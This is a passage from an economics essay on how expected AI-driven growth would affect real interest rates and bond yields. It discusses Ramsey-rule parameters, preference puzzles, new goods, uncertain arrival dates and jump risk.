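With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the economists' forecasts for 2050 imply a real rate of 3.5% in the ordinary case and 4.5% with rapid AI. The AI experts' forecasts imply 4% and 6.3%. Strictly, the forecaster should first subtract population growth from the growth forecasts, because the Ramsey rule uses consumption per person. An increase of one to two points would be hard to distinguish from other movements in bond yields, and the economists give the rapid scenario only a 14% chance.

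These medians leave out much of the uncertainty. Under rapid AI progress, the economists' typical 80% range for growth around 2050 runs from 1% to 7%, and the AI experts' range reaches 9.3%. Without the assumption of rapid progress, economists and superforecasters give growth above 10% a chance of less than 1%. The survey also has a selection problem, because only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts contacted took part. The organisers reweighted the economists by experience and region, which changed the results little, but people who agree to spend about eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

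### Why output growth can mislead

People cannot consume the part of output that they invest. As long as investment takes a steady share of output, consumption and output grow at the same rate, and a forecaster can use GDP growth per person in the Ramsey rule. But an AI boom would probably raise that share.

Suppose output grows by 10% a year for five years while investment rises from 25% to 45% of output. Output rises from 100 to 161, but consumption rises only from 75 to about 89, or 3.4% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real interest rate over those years averages about 4.4%. Using output growth instead of consumption growth would give a forecast of 11%. If investment then falls back to 25% over the next five years while output keeps growing at 10%, consumption grows by 17% a year and the interest rate is about 18%. The forecast based on output growth is therefore too high early in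 the boom and too low towards its end.

Consumption might also fall sharply at the start. If the world invested $25 trillion in AI in one year and took all of it from consumption, consumption would drop by almost a third. That drop should be left out of g because savers would not have expected it, and the interest rate afterwards depends on how fast consumption grows from its new, lower level. Including the drop could produce a negative interest rate just when capital was earning the most.

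### Why long yields move first

In the example of AI arriving in exactly ten years, short rates stayed at 3% until then only because the calculation assumed that consumption would keep growing at its old pace. A better reason is that the return to capital stays about the same, since news that AI will arrive in 2036 does not change the machines, workers and methods of 2026. A saver cannot lend for one year at 30%, because no borrower can yet earn 30% by investing the money. On the day of the news, yields jump only on bonds that mature after AI arrives.

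Short rates could rise gradually before transformative AI arrives. If people who expect to be rich save less, the capital stock grows more slowly, and scarcer capital earns more. With GATE's figures, a capital stock 10% below its previous path would raise the marginal product of capital from 8.6% to 9.2%, and the interest rate by the same 0.6 percentage points. But high future returns also give people a reason to save, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the saving rate could rise or fall.

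The short rate might not reach 30% on the day AI arrives, because machines take time to build and building them faster costs more. In GATE's default settings, spending an amount equal to the whole capital stock in a single year would enlarge the stock by only about 73%. While new machines are scarce, buyers bid up the price of existing ones, which lowers the return on each dollar they spend. Assuming an overnight jump from 3% to 31% makes the yield curve easy to calculate, but the jump is probably too abrupt for the first few years.

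### Is AI already raising the neutral rate?

Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if growth never becomes explosive, and Halperin thinks it is probably raising them already. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models this effect as a sudden improvement in AI that raises the demand for capital. Returns rise on every kind of capital, and most on AI capital. Longer lifespans reduce real rates because people save more for retirement. Yango proves that the two changes move returns in opposite directions whatever savers' preferences are.

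The size of the effect is harder to establish. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) models the neutral rate in the advanced economies as the rate that balances savers' supply of capital with demand from firms and governments. The modeled rate falls from about 5% in 1970 to about 0.6% in 2025 (plausible range 0 to 1.2%), then declines a little further. An AI-driven growth boom would add about one percentage point over several years. A lasting increase in the risk of inflation would add about as much, but faster. Rachel concludes that rates would return to their levels before the 2008 financial crisis only if several such changes happened together, or if one were much stronger than he assumes.

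Adding Rachel's entire AI effect to his 2025 baseline gives about 1.6%, while ten-year TIPS yielded 2.9% at the November 2026 auction. The comparison is rough because his figure covers all the advanced economies and the TIPS yield is for one country. The gap suggests that either AI is having a larger effect than in his scenario or other forces are also raising yields, as Yardeni Research's list of causes implies. Rachel thinks perhaps half of the jump in yields after the pandemic was a correction, because yields had earlier fallen further than the neutral rate.

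Rachel also assumes that people learn about each change only when it arrives. That assumption fits an unexpected growth slowdown better than it fits AI, which investors discuss every day. If investors expect a boom in the 2030s, long-term yields can rise before the boom affects the neutral rate.

AI investment has so far been small compared with the whole economy. Yango cites an estimate that US private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, roughly 1% of US output. The high returns on AI investment may not last. Korinek and Suh argue that computing power could earn high returns while it is scarce, but should earn the same as any other capital once there is enough of it, which may take a long time.

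AI could also increase the supply of savings. If machines replace workers, income moves from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the richest tenth of US households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, up from 71% in 2023. Rachel's model leaves inequality out, but he cites research suggesting that rising inequality may have lowered the neutral rate by about one percentage point over the past thirty years, which is about as much as AI raises it in his scenario.

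## Choosing how people value future consumption

To get an interest rate from a forecast of consumption, a forecaster using the Ramsey rule must also choose γ, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. The choice matters little at ordinary growth rates, but at 30% growth it can change the forecast interest rate by a hundred percentage points. The table uses a ρ of 1%, and its last column gives the 30-year zero-coupon yield in the earlier example, where everyone knows that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in exactly ten years.

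| γ | 1/γ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth | 30-year yield, jump in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 16% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 31% | 21.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4% | 46% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 61% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 9% | 121% | 83.7% |

Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 raises the interest rate by one percentage point when growth is 2% and by fifteen points when growth is 30%. For γ = 4 and 30% growth, the rule gives 121%, but the exact rate with yearly compounding is 188%.

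Time preference, ρ, is much less of a worry, because raising it by one percentage point raises the interest rate by one point at any growth rate. But experiments are little help in choosing it. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled laboratory and field experiments and found a mean discount rate of 33% a year after correcting for selective publication. With ρ at 33%, the real interest rate would be 33% even with no growth. Real yields on government bonds are far lower, so these experiments cannot be measuring the impatience that sets those yields.

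### Estimates from saving behaviour

Under power utility, 1/γ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how strongly people shift consumption over time when interest rates change. Economists usually estimate it by rearranging the Ramsey rule so that consumption growth equals (r − ρ)/γ, then regressing consumption growth on the real rate of return. If consumption grows 0.3 percentage points faster when the real return is one percentage point higher, the elasticity is 0.3 and γ is about 3.3.

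Hundreds of economists have chosen a value for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution without reaching agreement. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, lists well-known papers that set it anywhere from 0.2 to 2. Among them, Rudebusch and Swanson chose 0.5, citing a 2002 study by Vissing-Jorgensen as support, while Bansal and Yaron chose 1.5, citing the same study as evidence for a value well over 1.

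Havranek collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies. Their simple average is 0.5, and the average in the top five economics journals is 0.9, close to the value of 1 that gives the 31% benchmark. He then tested whether selective reporting biased these averages. Without it, imprecise studies should miss low as often as high, so the size of an estimate should not depend on its standard error. But the estimates rise by about two units for each unit of standard error, as they would if researchers kept searching until a result was statistically significant. Researchers also seem to discard negative estimates, which make no sense in the theory, and to keep large positive ones that are just as mistaken. He calculates that they may leave as many as three quarters of the negative estimates unpublished.

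After Havranek corrects for selective reporting, the average elasticity of intertemporal substitution estimated from economy-wide data is zero. Studies of individual households give about 0.2, and studies of households that own financial assets give 0.3 to 0.4, which he considers the best available figure. He finds no support for values above 0.8. The published version, *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015), adds that selective reporting distorts the estimates far more than any choice of method, except the choice between household and economy-wide data. A companion study of the same estimates, *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havránek, Horváth and colleagues), finds larger values in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares.

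An elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4 means γ is between 2.5 and 3.3, which gives a real rate of 76% to 101% at 30% growth. Even Havranek's upper limit of 0.8 gives 38.5%. The 31% benchmark already looks outlandish, but the estimates imply an even higher rate. At 2% growth, though, a γ of 2.5 to 3.3 gives a rate of 6% to 7.7%, at least twice the real yields of late 2026, when investors presumably expected growth of at least 2%. Either the elasticity estimates are too low or the Ramsey rule leaves out something that holds rates down.

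### Two puzzles from slower times

Economists have known since the 1980s that the rule fits ordinary data poorly. In *The Equity Premium: A Puzzle* (1985), Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared the standard model with US history from 1889 to 1978. Shares earned about 7% a year after inflation and short-term safe debt earned 0.8%, an equity premium of about 6.2 points. Consumption per person grew by an average of 1.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

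In the model, investors demand a premium on shares because shares do badly when people are poor and need money most. Consumption varied so little from year to year that this risk should have been small. Mehra and Prescott allowed γ as high as 10 and required only that the model's riskless rate stay below 4%, and the largest premium they could get was 0.35 percentage points.

A much higher γ would produce the missing six points. In the simplest version of the model, where owning shares means owning a share of total consumption, the equity premium is γ times the variance of consumption growth. The variance is about 0.0013, so γ has to be close to 50. Someone with a γ of 50 would give up almost 9% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%, and few people are that risk-averse.

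Raising γ also worsens the forecast of the riskless rate. With γ = 10 and ρ = 1%, growth adds 17.5 points in the Mehra-Prescott data and precautionary saving subtracts about 6, so the predicted riskless rate is a little over 12%, while the actual rate was 0.8%. Even γ = 2 gives more than 4%. Philippe Weil named this the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989, because it is hard to explain why people who dislike uneven consumption so much, and expect to be richer, lend at such low rates.

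Philip Trammell, in his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, describes the two puzzles as a single mismatch: people act as if γ were high when they choose between shares and bonds, but as if it were low when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. Growth never came near 30% between 1889 and 1978, a period that included two world wars and the Great Depression, yet the model still missed the riskless rate by several percentage points. The fixes economists have since proposed differ widely in their consequences for an AI boom.

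### Recursive preferences

One repair gives each attitude its own number. With recursive preferences, which Weil used and which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin also developed, a person boils the whole uncertain future down to a single certain amount that they would accept in its place, then weighs that amount against consumption today. Risk aversion, still written γ, governs the first step. The second depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, usually written ψ, which no longer has to equal 1/γ. If growth in one year says nothing about growth in the next, the riskless rate is

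r = ρ + G/ψ − ½γ(1 + 1/ψ)V,

where G is the growth of average consumption and V is the variance of growth. Setting ψ = 1/γ gives back the formula for power utility.

Suppose risk aversion is 10, ψ is 1.5, ρ is 1% and growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The riskless rate is then 2% when growth is 2%, and 20.7% when growth is 30%. High risk aversion no longer forces rates up, and at this level of uncertainty it barely affects either number. Chow and colleagues cite work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda, which concludes more generally that the elasticity of substitution still governs how much growth raises the rate, and that extinction risk raises it as before.

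Recursive preferences therefore help only if ψ is large, which the evidence does not support. Weil showed that separating risk aversion from ψ does not solve the puzzles by itself, because people who are reluctant to shift consumption over time still require a high riskless rate. With Havranek's ψ of 0.35, growth of 2% would add 5.7 percentage points to that rate. Researchers who model asset prices tend to choose a ψ of 1.5 or 2, partly because those values help their models match observed prices. Both are far above Havranek's upper limit of 0.8.

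### Habits and other people's consumption

Another fix is to let the value of money depend on what people are used to, which economists call an internal habit. Someone whose income tripled overnight might get little from another dollar. If it tripled over thirty years, they would have time to acquire expensive tastes, and another dollar would still matter to them. According to work that Chow and colleagues cite, faster growth still raises the real interest rate when habits are internal.

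External habits, or "keeping up with the Joneses", can eliminate the effect of expected growth on interest rates. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues describe, people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone richer by the same amount, that difference doesn't change, and an extra dollar is worth as much to each person as before. People then have no reason to save less, so interest rates stay the same. Rates would still rise if people feared extinction.

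This result depends on people measuring their lead in dollars. If they measure it in percentages instead, an extra $1,000 adds less to their lead when everyone around them spends ten times as much. Marginal utility then falls as fast as average consumption rises, whatever the value of γ, and the rule becomes r = ρ + g. At 30% growth the rate is 31% again. Status-seeking can therefore explain why rates would not move only if people with rich neighbours care as much about a $1,000 lead as people with poor neighbours do, which seems unlikely.

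### New goods

One objection is that new products can change how much people value additional consumption. Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to people's wellbeing, and that wellbeing cannot exceed some limit, however many horses people have. But a middle-class American today, who may own no horses, is probably better off than anyone in that society could ever become. New products raised that limit and gave people new reasons to want money.

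His model makes this precise. People spread their spending C evenly over a range of products N, and their utility is N times the utility of consuming C/N of each one. If spending and the range both double, consumption of each product stays the same, and so does the value of an extra dollar. With n for the yearly growth of the range, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − n).

Only products that differ enough from the old ones count towards n. A loaf twice the size of the old one does not count, because people could already buy two loaves.

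The idea can also account for low riskless rates. Scanlon's *New goods and asset prices* (2019) added growing product variety to the standard model and found that new groups of products raise future marginal utility, which encourages saving and lowers the riskless rate. Unpredictable changes in brands and quality also make marginal utility more volatile, which raises the equity premium. Similarly, according to the abstract of Trammell's 2023 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people can have steeply falling marginal utility at any one date and still save a lot because they expect better things to spend the money on later.

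Nicholas Decker takes the argument furthest, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, posted by the economist Tyler Cowen. Decker writes that growth consists partly of making more of the same things and partly of making things that nobody could make before. If goods keep the same price but become much better, each future dollar buys more utility, so people should save more. Falling interest rates might then be a sign of artificial general intelligence. His example is television, which has become both cheaper and better. Trammell's loaf of bread suggests that Decker's argument requires improvements that no quantity of the old product could match. An improvement that amounts to more of the same service works like a price cut, and statisticians try to count it as one.

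Medicine is the most likely source of new goods that would keep marginal utility high. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that AI will make money more valuable because it may buy extra decades of life. Halperin, who co-wrote the argument that the post disputes, told the Mercatus Center that he is optimistic about biomedical progress and new consumer goods. He and his co-authors accept that if new goods keep marginal utility high forever, the prospect of AI-driven growth would not change real rates.

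The usual reply is that this has never happened on the scale required. Another comment under the forum post argues that new goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. The commenter expects that most investors who foresaw AI causing a boom in their own consumption would expect money to matter less to them. If so, low rates would still be evidence that few investors foresee such a boom, but weaker evidence than the original argument claimed.

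Some arithmetic with Trammell's formula supports the reply. Take γ = 4, ρ = 1%, growth of 2% and a real rate of 3%. The numbers fit together if the product range grows by 1.5% a year, so that new products absorb three quarters of growth. What happens at 30% growth depends on how the range responds:

- If new products still absorb three quarters of growth, the range grows by 22.5% a year and the real rate is 31%, the same as with γ = 1 and no new goods.
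- If the range keeps growing at 1.5%, the rate is 115%.
- For the rate to stay at 3%, the range has to grow by 29.5%, so that new products absorb over 98% of growth.

An economist who picks γ = 1 because it fits today's yields has already allowed for the historical flow of new goods. Decker's conclusion requires AI to be much better at inventing products than at making more of the existing ones. That is possible, but AI could instead be much better at making existing products. A boom driven by robots that build houses and cars very cheaply would push the rate above the benchmark.

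Once machines can do all the work, technology determines the interest rate, so the desire to save for new products raises investment and growth but does not lower the rate. Falling rates are more plausible before full automation, when each additional machine still earns less than the last. After full automation, the rate measured in new products could still fall if machines keep getting cheaper relative to those products. For example, a machine that earns 30% a year but loses 20% of its value relative to the new products returns only about 10% when measured in those products.

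### Evidence that could settle the matter

Trammell's formula can be rearranged to give the growth of the product range as g − (r − ρ)/γ. The curvature of utility at a single date, γ, can be estimated from attitudes to risk, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much new goods matter. *People Are Less Risk-Averse Than Economists Think*, by Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, collects 1,021 estimates from studies that separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution. After correction for publication bias, the mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. With g at 2%, r at 3% and ρ at 1%, a γ of 1 implies that the product range is not growing, and a γ of 7 implies that it is growing by 1.7% a year, about 85% of g.

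Other evidence comes from what people pay for safety. A worker who accepts $1,000 a year less to avoid a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death values a statistical life at $10 million. In theory, this figure equals the utility of the rest of the worker's life divided by the marginal utility of a dollar, so it can rise because life has improved or because a dollar matters less. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, separate the two effects by using interest rates to infer the change in marginal utility. If the rate of time preference, ρ, is 1%, marginal utility falls at a yearly rate equal to the interest rate minus 1%.

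They calculate that in the United States the marginal utility of inflation-adjusted spending was roughly flat from 1940 to 2024, rising by 0.1% a year. Consumption grew by about 2% a year, so a fixed utility function with γ = 1 would imply that marginal utility fell by about four fifths over the period. They also estimate that lifetime utility rose more than fivefold, compared with about a doubling under the conventional method. Both findings are what one would expect if new goods had kept money valuable.

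The flat marginal utility is inferred from low interest rates, which are the thing in dispute, so anything else that held rates down would produce the same number. Trammell suggests one possible cause in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. Savers may have been guarding against a catastrophe that never came, so marginal utility kept falling faster than they expected. He also thinks the value of life may have grown more slowly than in his main data. In one set of estimates it rises by more than 1% for each 1% rise in consumption, and in another by only 0.5 to 0.6%.

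The result is also sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the correct rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940, which is hard to believe given that the country gained antibiotics and air travel over that time. The choice of period matters too. Trammell and Jones put the fall in real marginal utility from 1980 to 2024 at 0.9% a year, so each point of consumption growth came with about 0.45 points of interest above ρ. If ρ were zero instead of 1%, that ratio would be about 0.95.

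A decisive test needs a measure of marginal utility that does not come from bond yields. Surveys could ask investors what an extra $10,000 would be worth to them in 2045 if they were ten times richer by then, and whether expecting to be that rich would change how much they save now. Their answers would be guesses, but bond prices reflect such guesses.

Historical evidence may not be enough to predict what happens after an acceleration, since growth at 30% for 25 years would make output about 700 times as large. Trammell writes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that he has "no idea" how people would then trade variety against quantity. He adds that new goods can distort measured growth. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year, and then somebody invents the string quartet, whose output grows by only 1%. As spending moves to music, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%,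 although people are better off than before. Many new products could thus lower both the g in the forecast and the amount that each point of growth adds to the interest rate, and a forecaster who ignored them would overestimate the interest rate for both reasons.

Current simulations of an AI boom are of little help here. *GATE* has one representative household and a simple description of demand that doesn't model in detail how goods complement or replace one another.

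### A rule for choosing and reporting parameters

These theories give different values for k, the number of percentage points by which the real interest rate rises for each extra point of consumption growth. In the plain Ramsey rule k is γ, and with recursive preferences it is 1/ψ. When people judge their consumption as a percentage of everyone else's, k is 1. When growth also brings new goods, k is γ times the share of extra growth that goes into more of the existing products.

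A value of k is easier to defend than a combination of γ, ρ and assumptions about products. It also makes sense to start from the market real yield, about 3% in late 2026, and add k times the expected change in growth. This avoids having to explain the current level of rates, which the theory has never done well, but it assumes that precautionary saving, the demand for safe bonds and everything else that affects the current yield will stay the same. The next table assumes that investors now expect growth of 2%.

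| k | Reason to choose it | Real rate at 5% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New goods or external habits cancel the effect | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | US marginal utility since 1980, with ρ at 1% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 1 | Fits present yields with ρ at 1% | 6% | 31% |
| 3 | Havranek's estimate for asset owners | 12% | 87% |

A reasonable forecast would use 1 as the central value, also report results for 0.5 and 3, and assign k = 0 a separate probability instead of averaging it in. Someone who puts a 20% chance on k = 0 should state that figure, because it is also the chance that bond yields would contain no information about a coming boom.

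The forecaster should then compare the calculated interest rate with the return to capital underlying the growth path. An 87% interest rate requires machines that earn 87%, which hardly any model of full automation predicts. If machines earn 30%, ρ is 1% and k is 3, savers will save only enough for consumption to grow about 10% a year. A forecaster who believes in the high value of k should therefore lower the growth forecast before publishing the interest rate.

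## Pricing a sudden break instead of steady growth

A forecaster who has chosen a growth path and a value of k must also estimate when growth will speed up. The 21.7% yield in the known-arrival example depends on everyone knowing the date. Nobody knows it, and accounting for that uncertainty removes most of the predicted rise in long yields.

### What "smooth" means in the standard models

Standard models treat consumption growth as a steady trend with random noise. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, starts from the usual version, in which the logarithm of output per person rises by a constant amount each year plus a normally distributed shock. He sets the trend at 2.5% a year and the standard deviation of the shocks at two percentage points. Under these assumptions, a year of 30% growth is about twelve standard deviations above the trend, so it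 effectively never happens.

More elaborate models let people be unsure of the growth trend but usually keep it steady. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model, people do not know how much AI will add to growth but expect it to add the same amount every year, starting ten years ahead. Beliefs about that amount again follow a bell curve and are independent of everything else that affects growth. Andrews and Farboodi call these assumptions restrictive.

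Economic growth fits a bell curve in the decades economists usually use to set their models' parameters. Barro tested this using kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which equals 3 for a bell curve. For growth in the G7 countries from 1954 to 2004, kurtosis was between 2.4 and 3.9, and standard tests did not reject a bell curve. From 1890 to 2004 it was above 5 in every country, and about 41 in Germany and 49 in Japan. The standard deviation of German growth was 2.4 percentage points from 1954 to 2004 and 9 from 1890 to 2004. A model calibrated to data from 1954 to 2004 therefore leaves out the world wars and the Depression, and it doesn't allow for a sudden rise in growth either.

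The standard models also assume that the law and the currency continue as before, so a bond that promises one unit of consumption delivers it.

### A bond whose buyers do not know the date

In a simple example, a coin toss decides whether consumption grows by 2% or 30% a year for the next thirty years. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a bond that pays a dollar after thirty years is worth 40.7 cents if growth turns out to be 2%, and less than a hundredth of a cent if it turns out to be 30%. Before the toss, the bond is worth the average of the two, 20.3 cents, which is a yield of 5.3%. The Ramsey rule applied to the average growth rate of 16% gives a yield of 17%.

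For a single year, the same even chance of 2% or 30% growth gives a rate of 16.0% (15.5% with yearly compounding, as in the earlier example), which is much closer to the rule. Over one year, a dollar in the fast future is worth about three quarters as much as a dollar in the slow one, so both futures affect the price. After thirty years at 30%, it is worth almost nothing by comparison, and nearly all of the price comes from the slow future.

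A more realistic version gives transformative AI a constant yearly arrival rate, h. The chance that it has not arrived by year T is e^(−hT). Let r₀ be the Ramsey rate at the old growth rate and r₁ the Ramsey rate at the new one, with continuous compounding throughout. The price of a bond that pays one unit in year T has two parts:

1. If AI has not arrived by year T, the payment is worth e^(−r₀T) today. Multiplying by the chance of that future gives e^(−(r₀+h)T).
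2. If AI arrives in year s, the payment is worth e^(−r₀s − r₁(T−s)), because the old rate applies until s and the new rate applies afterwards. The chance of arrival in a short interval around s is h·e^(−hs) times the length of the interval. Adding up over all dates from 0 to T gives the second part.

The sum of the two is

P = [(r₁ − r₀)·e^(−(r₀+h)T) − h·e^(−r₁T)] / (r₁ − r₀ − h),

and the yield is −ln(P)/T. (The formula needs a small change if r₁ − r₀ happens to equal h exactly.)

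With r₀ = 3% and r₁ = 31%, as before, and h = 3%, the chance that AI arrives within thirty years is 59%. The thirty-year bond costs 18.5 cents and yields 5.6%, which is 2.6 points more than it would without AI. A forecaster using average growth would calculate that AI is present for an average of 10.2 of the thirty years, which raises average growth by 9.5 points, and would conclude that the yield should also rise by 9.5 points, nearly four times the correct increase.

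Of the 18.5 cents, 16.5 come from futures in which AI has not arrived, although those futures have only a 41% chance. Arrival in the last five years contributes 1.4 cents, because people will not yet be much richer when the bond pays. Arrival in the first 25 years has a 53% chance but contributes little more than half a cent.

Averaging growth works as a shortcut for a modest boom but becomes less accurate for larger ones. The next table holds h at 3% and varies growth after arrival.

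| Growth after arrival | Rise in 30-year yield, from bond prices | Rise from average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 33.4 |

Raising growth from 30% to 100% adds only 0.3 points to the yield, because bonds are already close to worthless in the futures with AI. For the same reason, the disagreement about preferences matters much less. Values of k from 0.5 to 3 gave rates from 17% to 87% when everyone foresaw 30% growth, but they give thirty-year yields of 5.2% to 5.9% when h is 3%. The chance of arrival matters far more, since the yield rises by 0.9 points at h = 1% and by 8.5 points at h = 10%. If k = 0, however, yields do not move at all, because new goods keep money as valuable as before.

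Yields would give only a mild warning. With h at 3%, the one-year yield is 3.4%, the ten-year yield is 5.0% and the thirty-year yield is 5.6%, and they stay there until AI arrives, as long as h doesn't change. When AI arrives, every yield jumps to 31%, and a thirty-year bond loses more than 99.9% of its price. A single forecast of "the thirty-year yield in 2035" therefore averages two very different outcomes, so a forecaster should give the yields before and after arrival separately.

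In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that uncertainty about timing does not change the core logic of their argument, and they later put a distribution of arrival dates into a model. They are right about the direction of the effect, but uncertainty greatly reduces its size. Growth of 30% raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points when it is certain and already under way, but by less than three when it is only somewhat more likely than not to arrive within the life of the bond.

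### A ceiling on the rise in yields

The same reasoning gives a limit that needs no forecast of growth after arrival. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives by year T. Futures without it contribute (1 − p)·e^(−r₀T) to the bond's price, whatever happens in the others. Futures with it cannot contribute less than zero, since nobody has to pay to get rid of a bond. The price is therefore at least (1 − p)·e^(−r₀T), and taking logarithms shows that the yield can rise by at most

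−ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of arrival before the bond matures | Ceiling, 10-year bond | Ceiling, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 46.1 | 15.4 |

A 50% chance that the break arrives within thirty years adds at most 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield, even if growth afterwards is infinite. With a constant arrival rate h, the ceiling is h, so the rise of 2.6 in the worked case is close to its ceiling of 3 points. For short bonds the ceiling is often too high to be useful. With γ at 1, growth of 30% could add no more than 28 points to any yield, even if it began today.

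Even a small chance that AI never arrives greatly lowers the forecast yield. If everyone knows that AI will arrive and bring explosive growth in exactly ten years, the thirty-year yield is 21.7%. If people think there is a 1% chance that it never arrives, the yield is 17.3%, and with a 10% chance it is 10.6%, about half the yield under certainty.

The same ceiling applies to extinction, because a bond is worth zero if nobody is left to collect it. *AI could send interest rates higher*, a Blockworks financial newsletter, describes two scenarios from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In one, machines end scarcity, and in the other they become malevolent and both the human population and output per person fall to zero. The newsletter suggests, half in jest, that interest rates might then fall to zero too, but the fear of extinction raises them beforehand.

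The ceiling depends on two conditions. First, growth in the futures without transformative AI has to stay at its old rate. If ordinary AI raises that growth to 4%, r₀ rises by two points and the ceiling applies on top of that. Second, a bond must give its owner nothing but its payment, and owning something else must bring no special advantage when AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, drops the second condition. In his model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. As households race to invest beforehand, one-year rates reach 10–16% in the baseline scenarios, before AI has produced anything.

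### Jumps in the level of consumption

In the worked case, only the growth rate changes when transformative AI arrives. The level of consumption does not jump, so the rate on very short loans stays at 3% until then. A break could also change the level of consumption almost at once, if it made goods suddenly cheap or put many people out of work.

Suppose that consumption jumps to J times its old level when the break comes. Marginal utility then becomes J^(−γ) times what it was. Over a short time dt the chance of this is h·dt, so average marginal utility changes by h(J^(−γ) − 1)dt. The interest rate moves in the opposite direction, and the riskless short rate becomes

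r = ρ + γg + h(1 − J^(−γ)).

With a yearly chance of 1%, the jump term has these values:

| Consumption after the jump | Effect on the rate, γ = 1 | Effect on the rate, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| 50% higher | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 25% lower | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| 50% lower | −1.0 | −15.0 |

A gain, however large, can only reduce marginal utility to zero, so it can raise the interest rate by at most h. A loss can lower the rate without limit. If γ is 4 and the break brings either a 50% gain or a 25% loss, a 27% chance that it brings the loss is enough to cancel the gain's effect on the rate. If the loss is 50%, a 5% chance is enough.

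In the baseline of Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a break with a yearly chance of up to 1% raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share, leaving that investor 25% worse off. The 50% and the 25% are assumptions, not estimates. With γ at 4, they imply that the short rate rises by 0.8 points if the forecaster uses the economy's consumption and falls by 2.2 points if the forecaster uses the investor's. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a specification and a set of tests, and AI agents wrote everything after the preface. In a larger model by Maresca, the riskless rate also falls, nearly to zero, while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

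### Rare disasters and rare booms

Economists have studied sudden falls in output for decades because the risk of them could explain why shares return so much more than safe assets and why riskless rates are so low. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors hold safe assets for fear of something like the Great Depression, but most economists thought the disasters he assumed were too large and too frequent. Barro tested this against the records of 35 countries over the twentieth century. He counted 60 episodes in which output per person fell by 15% or more, excluding falls at the ends of wars that came from governments buying fewer weapons. This implies a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%.

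With γ at 4 and time preference at 3%, Barro's model without disasters gives a riskless rate of 12.7%, while short-term government bills in the G7 earned 1.7% a year after inflation from 1954 to 2004. Putting his sixty falls into the jump term lowers the rate by about 11 points. Barro also assumes that governments partly default in 40% of disasters, which makes their bills less valuable as protection. This shrinks the reduction to about 9 points and gives a rate of 3.8%.

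The ten falls of 45% or more, all of them in Europe and Asia during the Second World War, account for about two thirds of the average marginal utility after a disaster. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe that people survive therefore has to think hard about how deep it could be, because knowing only its yearly probability is little help in pricing it.

Barro notes that his results would be similar if favourable jumps of the same size were as likely as disasters, because extra consumption matters much less to people who are already better off. The same holds for larger favourable jumps, since even a 1.7% yearly chance of unlimited wealth would add at most 1.7 points to the interest rate, while the disasters subtract 11.

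Wars and depressions are a poor guide to how often AI might cause a disaster, since none of the sixty came from a new technology. Barro's method of modelling them is easier to apply to AI. The falls he studied lasted up to eight years, but he treats each as a single jump containing the whole loss, reasoning that its length probably matters less than its size. A forecaster could treat a transition to AI that takes several years the same way.

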